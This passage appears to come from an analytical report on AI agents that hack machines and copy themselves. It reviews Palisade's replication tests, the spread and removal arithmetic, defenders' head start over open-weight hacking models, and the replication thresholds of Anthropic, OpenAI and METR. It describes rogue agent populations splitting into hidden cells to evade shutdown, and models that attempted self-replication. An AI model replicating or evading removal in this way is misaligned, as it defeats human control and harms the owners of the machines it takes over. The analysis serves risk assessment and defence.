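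None of these response times would stop copies that double every hour. Two days is long enough for 48 doublings, so the population would run out of suitable machines before anyone responded. Response times matter much more if copies double every two days. If defenders then took two days on average to remove a copy, the population would shrink. If they took three days, it would double about every 52 days, and if they took ten, about every 2.8 days.

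An average can mislead if defenders never clean some machines. Suppose they remove four out of five new copies almost immediately, but the fifth lands on a machine nobody looks after. At *b* = 0.35, each copy on a neglected machine places 0.07 copies a day on other neglected machines, so the number of surviving copies doubles every ten days, however well defenders protect everything else.

National borders, like neglect, could delay defences. Palisade's chain of copies ran through four countries, on machines from three hosting companies. Crossing a border was no harder for the agent than moving within a region, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, but Palisade thinks shutting down such a chain would be a jurisdictional nightmare. A hosting company can delete a copy on its own servers. If it doesn't cooperate, defenders in another country have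 to get help from local authorities, and the copy can continue spreading while they wait. Countries that respond quickly would then face repeated attacks from copies in countries that don't.

### Thirteen thousand copies in 12 hours

Palisade built a public simulator that applies the success rates and copying times from its tests to a much larger population. In one scenario, a single Opus agent produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. This figure roughly follows from Palisade's measurements. If every copy tries again every 45 minutes and succeeds 81% of the time, the population grows by a factor of 1.81 per round, reaching about 13,000 (1.81¹⁶) after the 16 rounds that fit into 12 hours.

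Palisade calls this an upper limit. The simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the tests, where the agents already knew which machine to attack. Each copy would need two data-centre processors, so 13,000 copies would need 26,000. Sending 119 gigabytes to each copy would mean transferring about 1.5 million gigabytes in half a day.

The calculation also needs every copy to be as capable as Opus 4.6, but the Qwen model that Opus installed succeeded only about 19% of the time. If the original Opus agent kept working and all its copies succeeded at that rate, there would be about 65 copies after 12 hours. Even that may be an overestimate, because success rates were lower in later rounds of the tests.

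Removing copies quickly would also greatly reduce their spread. With copies as good as Opus, an average removal time of two hours would leave about 33 copies after 12 hours instead of 13,000, and an average under about 76 minutes would stop the growth. People would struggle to find and clean machines that quickly, but software that automatically disconnects suspicious machines might be fast enough.

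### How long is the defenders' head start?

Defenders get a head start if they can use a powerful model before attackers have one as good. Anthropic tried to give them that head start with Project Glasswing in April 2026. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that Mythos Preview's ability to build complete attacks was one of the main reasons for not making it generally available.

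GLM-5.3 came out about four months later. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws in Google Chrome's code engine, it built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56 of 410, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of tasks and Mythos in 6% on a harder internal test at Anthropic.

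Despite these results, GLM-5.3 still trailed the best closed models of August. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for the newer Mythos 5. In a six-hour test on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multistage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that closed models began to make similar progress with GPT-5.2, in December 2025.

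Some of GLM-5.3's skill may also come from remembering code it saw in training. Irregular tested whether the model could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Remembered code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Chrome's engine is also open source, so memory might have helped on ExploitBench. But Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so memory didn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage over Mythos Preview.

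AISI and CAISI have also estimated the gap between open-weight and closed models. In May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, an earlier open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier. In September, according to Kumari, CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind on hacking.

| Open-weight model | Ability tested | Lag behind closed models | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months | AISI |
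| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined score | About 4 months | CAISI |

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier on hacking appears to have shrunk since 2025, but its size depends on what the test measures. GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on separate tasks than on long attacks, though AISI considers the long-attack comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than there were separate tasks. Results on separate tasks may be a good guide to how soon a criminal can use an open-weight model as an assistant. The longer lag on long attacks is more relevant to agents working alone.

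A lag can also close suddenly. In July, the US and UK institutes found that Kimi K3, another open-weight model, did not reach the most serious stage of an attack on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models reached it on an average of 20. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this result as a sign that the alarm about open-weight models might be exaggerated. But Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 a few weeks after its launch produced a very different result, at least for that model.

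Defenders may get less time than these figures suggest, because attackers can sometimes obtain a closed model. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was investigating how a group of users had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through an outside supplier. But Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the hacking risk, which may have given defenders slightly more than four months.

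### What a head start is worth

If a defender starts work as soon as the head start begins, the period of exposure is the time needed to fix and install everything, less the length of the head start. With a four-month head start, a fix that takes three months is finished a month early, and one that takes twelve months leaves eight months of exposure.

| Time to fix and install | 4-month head start | 7-month head start | 10-month head start |
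|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Protected in time | Protected in time | Protected in time |
| 6 months | 2 months exposed | Protected in time | Protected in time |
| 12 months | 8 months exposed | 5 months exposed | 2 months exposed |
| Never | Exposed indefinitely | Exposed indefinitely | Exposed indefinitely |

Defenders won't find every flaw on the first day of a head start. If they have a four-month head start, find a flaw after three months and need another three to fix it, the system is exposed for two months. A backlog can also leave systems exposed. A project that receives 100 reports at once and can handle ten a month will have 60 left after four months and need another six months to clear them. It would have to work two and a half times as fast to finish before the head start ends.

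Even when defenders have a head start, publishing a fix is also dangerous because attackers can use the patch to develop an attack. Few people could do this within hours while only selected defenders had Mythos Preview, but anyone with suitable hardware may be able to once a comparable open-weight model is available. Users are then exposed from the time the fix becomes public until they install it, and finding the flaw months earlier doesn't shorten that period. In the Firefox example, users waited a median of 19 days just for the release.

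### Could defenders stay ahead?

AI can speed up repairs as well as attacks. OpenAI's Aardvark agent searches code for flaws and proposes patches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Mozilla now publishes small Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. Xiao and colleagues would prefer to prevent flaws by rewriting critical software in programming languages that rule out common memory errors. That protection would outlast any head start, but rewriting old software takes a long time.

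Defenders can also benefit from open-weight models. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving them to a few closed-model companies. This is reasonable, because a small project that didn't get access through Glasswing had no head start for an open release to take away, though it still has to use the model before attackers do.

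The scarcity of suitable hardware is probably the best reason to expect defenders to keep up with self-replicating agents. GLM-5.3 needs 306 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone, and Tom's Hardware estimates that running it at a useful speed would take eight Nvidia H200 processors, which rent for about $30 an hour. An owner who lost the use of that hardware would lose over $700 a day, which is a strong reason to investigate. Monitoring software could also detect signs of the agent, which Air and colleagues list as large file transfers, unusual processor use, new programs serving a model, and network scanning. Most of these happen every day in data centres that host AI models, so defenders there would need to know what each machine was supposed to be doing.

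Hardware costs are much less of an obstacle to hacking without replication. Tom's Hardware calculates that generating 100 million tokens with GLM-5.3 on rented processors would cost $8,422 and take eleven and a half days. It says this expense and the cost of abliteration (removing the model's refusals) may be the biggest hurdle for attackers. But attackers can download a model that someone else has already paid to abliterate, and they may not need the largest one. Anthropic had the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combine two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's time and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40.

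Household devices are plentiful, but most are too weak to run a capable model alone. Anthropic instead split one model across 15 television boxes. Bailey considers "self-replicating" something of a misnomer for such a system. Splitting a model also makes it fragile. If the model stops when any box drops out, and a box lasts ten days on average before someone resets or cleans it, the group will last only about 16 hours, less time than an agent on such boxes would need to set up a model on one new device. Spare boxes would help, as would boxes that nobody touches for months. If boxes lasted 300 days on average, the group would last about 20 days.

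### Which machines can defenders protect in time?

Defenders have a good chance of keeping up on browsers and office computers that update themselves. Four months is long enough to fix many flaws in Firefox or Windows and deliver the updates. Users will still be exposed for a short time after each patch is published, but companies can shorten that time by getting fixes installed sooner.

In data centres, copying could take less than an hour, so a team that needs two or three days to react would be too late. Defenders there have to prevent the break-in or respond automatically. But data-centre machines are relatively few and valuable, and specialists run them, so owners can afford strong monitoring. Palisade expects hardened defences to stop most attempts immediately.

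The argument that defences will lag is strongest for neglected household devices. A head start for defenders doesn't help a machine that never receives updates, and copies that double in number every few days spread fast enough if nobody removes them for months. Ordinary botnets have survived for decades in much the same way. Zhou and Freeman recommend making systems harder to infect while also preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". Replicators on household devices would be slow and short of computing power, so for some time they would probably be a persistent nuisance more than powerful attackers.

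Hospitals, factories and companies with old software face the more serious delay. Many can't install fixes within four months, and an agent can damage their systems from a rented or hijacked server elsewhere, without copying itself onto their machines. For these organisations, the date when capable open-weight hacking models become available matters more than the date when such models can replicate, although replication would make a continuing attack harder to stop at its source.

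## Should safety thresholds treat replication separately?

Companies have good reason to test for replication separately, but a separate threshold would be most useful for models whose weights will be public. Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep the weights of their leading models private, have both stopped treating replication as grounds for stricter safeguards.

### What a threshold does

A capability threshold is a level of ability, specified in advance, at which a company promises to apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

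Choosing a threshold means guessing the order in which abilities will arrive. Suppose a company needs six months to build its safeguards and starts when one of its models first replicates. If its models become dangerous hackers six months later, the safeguards are ready just in time. If they became dangerous hackers three months before the first replication, the company goes nine months without adequate safeguards.

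### How Anthropic dropped its replication trigger

Anthropic (2023) made replication one of two triggers for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of safeguards. The other trigger was a substantial increase in the risk that someone would use the model to cause a catastrophe. A model would meet the replication trigger if it had an overall success rate of 50% on a list of tasks, in a laboratory where nobody tried to stop it. Anthropic also had to count abilities that extra training could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost.

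ASL-3 required Anthropic to protect a model's weights well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them, and to release the model only after experts had tested it for catastrophic risks. The research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In version 2 of its policy (October 2024), Anthropic turned the replication trigger into a checkpoint. Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically require ASL-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its closing list of changes that the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and now believed that replication at the level it had first considered didn't require ASL-3. In the same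 version, Anthropic also added a threshold for AI research, because rapid progress there could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks.

The checkpoint measured general software skill more than replication. In the May 2025 version, a model reached it if it could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic mentioned replication only as an example of another capability such a model might be approaching.

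Version 3, from February 2026, has no replication threshold. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy, none of them specific to replication: it had struggled to tell whether models had passed a threshold or only come close, governments had acted slowly, and a single company could not meet some of the higher safety levels.

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for automated research, and one for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. The last threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, such as agents working inside an AI company. It would cover a rogue deployment at Anthropic but not a worm on television boxes. Version 3.4 took effect three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, so it can't reflect anything Anthropic learned from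 the attack.

Putting replication back on the list would also achieve less than having it there did in 2023. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its competitors from recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone. It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead, but only once it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

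### Why OpenAI moved replication to a research category

OpenAI used to include replication in a category called Model Autonomy, which it tracked closely. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, so OpenAI measures it for each major release and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories, which OpenAI studies and develops tests for. Air and colleagues point out that replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

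OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models for long-range autonomy and replication weren't mature enough. It considered self-improvement a plausible, new and possibly irreversible risk. OpenAI could still change this decision, since its listed response to replication is to make it a tracked category.

Outside commentators disagreed about the change. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new research categories, but thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked moving autonomy and replication into them. He thought OpenAI was clearly wrong to call these risks immature, and cited the AI Security Institute's RepliBench results, published the same week, as evidence that models were close to replicating.

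OpenAI's criteria help to settle this disagreement. A capability must meet all five to become a tracked category, and the 2026 results strengthen the case that replication meets some of them.

| OpenAI's criterion | Does replication meet it after the 2026 tests? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a route from the capability to severe harm | Partly. An AI worm has spread through a test network, but one that did severe harm would have to survive real defences |
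| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for harm | More than in 2025. Tests of the whole chain now exist, but only against weak targets |
| Severe: thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not shown. Anthropic estimates that two million hijacked household devices would have the computing power of 40 data-centre processors |
| Net new: impossible with the tools of 2021 | Partly. Worms are old, but a worm that reads security advisories and adapts its attacks is new |
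| Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably, on devices that nobody monitors or updates |

So thezvi's objection is now stronger on measurement, but OpenAI can still reasonably say that nobody has shown how replication alone would cause harm on that scale.

OpenAI's definition of replication also leaves a gap, because a model that could spread only across weak machines might count as neither a replication risk nor a cybersecurity risk. An agent meets the definition only if it can cause severe harm without using abilities from a tracked category. Hacking is a tracked category, so OpenAI would presumably treat an agent that spreads by hacking as a cybersecurity risk. But the lower of OpenAI's two cybersecurity thresholds requires a model to automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or to automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. The agents in Palisade's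 replication test broke into servers with no defences, which might not meet that threshold.

This gap matters little for OpenAI's own weights, because a model would need excellent hacking skills to steal them. The gap matters more if an OpenAI model installs an open-weight model on machines it has taken over, as GPT-5.4 did in Palisade's test.

### METR's rogue replication threat model

METR set out its rogue replication threat model in November 2024. According to Air and colleagues, the model treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. METR thought shutting down hidden clusters of such agents would be impractical, but it still gave priority to measuring general autonomy and adaptation.

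A rogue population can establish itself only if the weights are available outside the developer's control. The agents must then obtain money or machines and survive attempts to remove them.

The agents could make themselves harder to remove by splitting into separate cells that hide in different ways. Police have rarely eliminated hacker networks completely, even with great effort, and an agent might not need superhuman ability to copy the hackers' methods. Suppose a population has 200 cells and the authorities have a 95% chance of finding each one. On average, ten cells survive, and the chance of finding all 200 is about one in 29,000. If the surviving cells double every month, the population is back to 200 in a little over four months.

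This calculation assumes that the cells fail independently, but copies of one model probably share the same blind spots. Governments and companies could also restrict the supply of powerful processors once they knew about the threat, which would make it harder for the agents to keep up with legitimate users. A population of agents that nobody can eliminate might still be unable to take over anything or even do much damage.

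The number of copies that agents can keep running also depends on their income. Tom's Hardware's figure of about $30 an hour for eight data-centre processors implies that 1,000 copies of a model that needs two processors each would cost about $66 million a year to run. To earn that much while hiding from the police, agents would need a wide range of skills besides copying files.

This is a good argument for METR's priorities, because the skills needed to earn money and adapt to setbacks would make an agent dangerous whether or not it replicated. By autumn 2025, METR's work on capabilities combined autonomy with the automation of AI research, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR wanted to find better predictors of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control.

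The 2026 results support the threat model's early steps much more than its later ones. Small open-weight models can now install themselves on new machines, so a rogue population wouldn't have to begin with a theft from an AI company. Agents can also hijack machines instead of renting them, so they wouldn't need money if they could find enough suitable targets. But none of the 2026 replication tests measured whether agents could keep a hidden population running while people searched for it, so METR's judgement that a shutdown would be impractical remains largely untested.

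A test of those concealment skills would be useful even to a company that considers copying harmless. If a model clearly couldn't hide its copies or replace lost ones, the company would have a strong argument that the model couldn't sustain a rogue population.

### Would a general threshold catch replication?

Claude Opus 4.6 shows that a threshold for AI research ability can miss the ability to replicate. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that the model had not reached the threshold then in force, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. But it usually succeeded in Palisade's replication test.

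Anthropic's checkpoint for software tasks of two to eight hours would probably have given some warning of autonomous replication. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, so it would presumably have reached the checkpoint while still failing most replication attempts. However, Opus 4.6 followed only about three months later.

A separate replication trigger might have changed very little in this case. The 2023 trigger would have required ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic had already switched on for relevant models in May 2025, primarily because of chemical and biological weapons.

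One advantage of replication as a threshold is that evaluators can see whether a copy answers questions. Judging whether a model could replace a junior researcher is much harder. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Even so, a replication test can give an ambiguous result. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of the 36 runs where it cooperated. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 50%, so a company with a 50% threshold couldn't be very confident that the model was below it. Counting refusals as failures or choosing a different target would also change the score.

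A general threshold is more likely to miss a small open-weight model. Qwen3.6-27B replicated about as often as GPT-5.4, but small models like it were behind GLM-5.2 in general ability, and GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models. A threshold set to catch the most capable models of late 2026 would be far too high to catch Qwen3.6-27B.

A general test of a model alone would also miss the capability a better harness can add. In the worm built by Guan and colleagues, a better harness made a modest model more capable.

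### Testing replication separately without a separate trigger

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests self-replication as a separate risk, alongside cyber offence and uncontrolled AI research. For the February 2026 edition, it selected 13 models, including seven open-weight models with between 27 billion and a trillion parameters. The selection therefore included small models that a company testing only its own products would not examine.

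Separate tests can also measure whether models try to copy themselves, which general tests of coding or planning can't. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. A model that tries to replicate but can't might stay below a capability threshold and still deserve closer monitoring.

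The risks a company includes in its framework now matter beyond its own policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first. California, New York and the European Union have since started to require developers of leading models to publish frameworks for catastrophic risks. A company that omits replication from its framework gives regulators and the public less to check.

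But more thresholds also mean more work. In its first year with the policy, Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to favour frequent evaluations over thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months. A separate replication test would take up the same staff's time. If its results nearly always matched those of the general test, the staff could better spend that time testing agents against active defenders.

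### Which design suits which order of arrival?

A company doesn't know in advance which of the three hypotheses about the order of arrival is correct, so it needs safety thresholds that work reasonably well under all of them.

| If replication arrives | A separate replication threshold | A general autonomy threshold |
|---|---|---|
| With other dangerous abilities | Mostly duplicates the general one, but may catch a mistake in it | Works well |
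| Before them | Gives early warning, possibly long before strict safeguards are worth their cost | Misses models that can spread but do little else |
| After them | Comes too late | Gives a warning before replication |

The right column looks better if replication means surviving on the internet for months, which probably takes more skill than many harmful attacks. A company that waited for a model to do this before tightening its safeguards would wait far too long. A separate threshold makes more sense for easy replication onto weak machines. Several models could already do that in early 2026, when they were still poor independent researchers.

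The best design for a closed-model company is therefore close to Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint, but with a real replication test instead of general software tasks. If a model replicated easily, the company would test it further for concealment, hacking and long-term survival. It would apply strict safeguards depending on those results, or on its general and cybersecurity thresholds. This would avoid treating every model that can install Qwen as a potential catastrophe, while still covering models that can spread across weak machines but can't attack strong ones.

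An open-weight developer has more reason to set a separate threshold for replication, because it can't add safeguards after release. Its main safeguard is deciding whether and when to release the model. A delay would at least give defenders time to fix some of the weaknesses the model exploited in tests.

Such a developer would have to set the limit well below the level that worries it, as Anthropic did in 2023 when it counted abilities that cheap extra training could bring out. In Anthropic's installation experiment, the first Qwen3.5-9B agents succeeded 45% of the time, but notes from earlier agents later raised the rate to 84%. A developer with a 50% limit that tested only the first agents would have approved the release.
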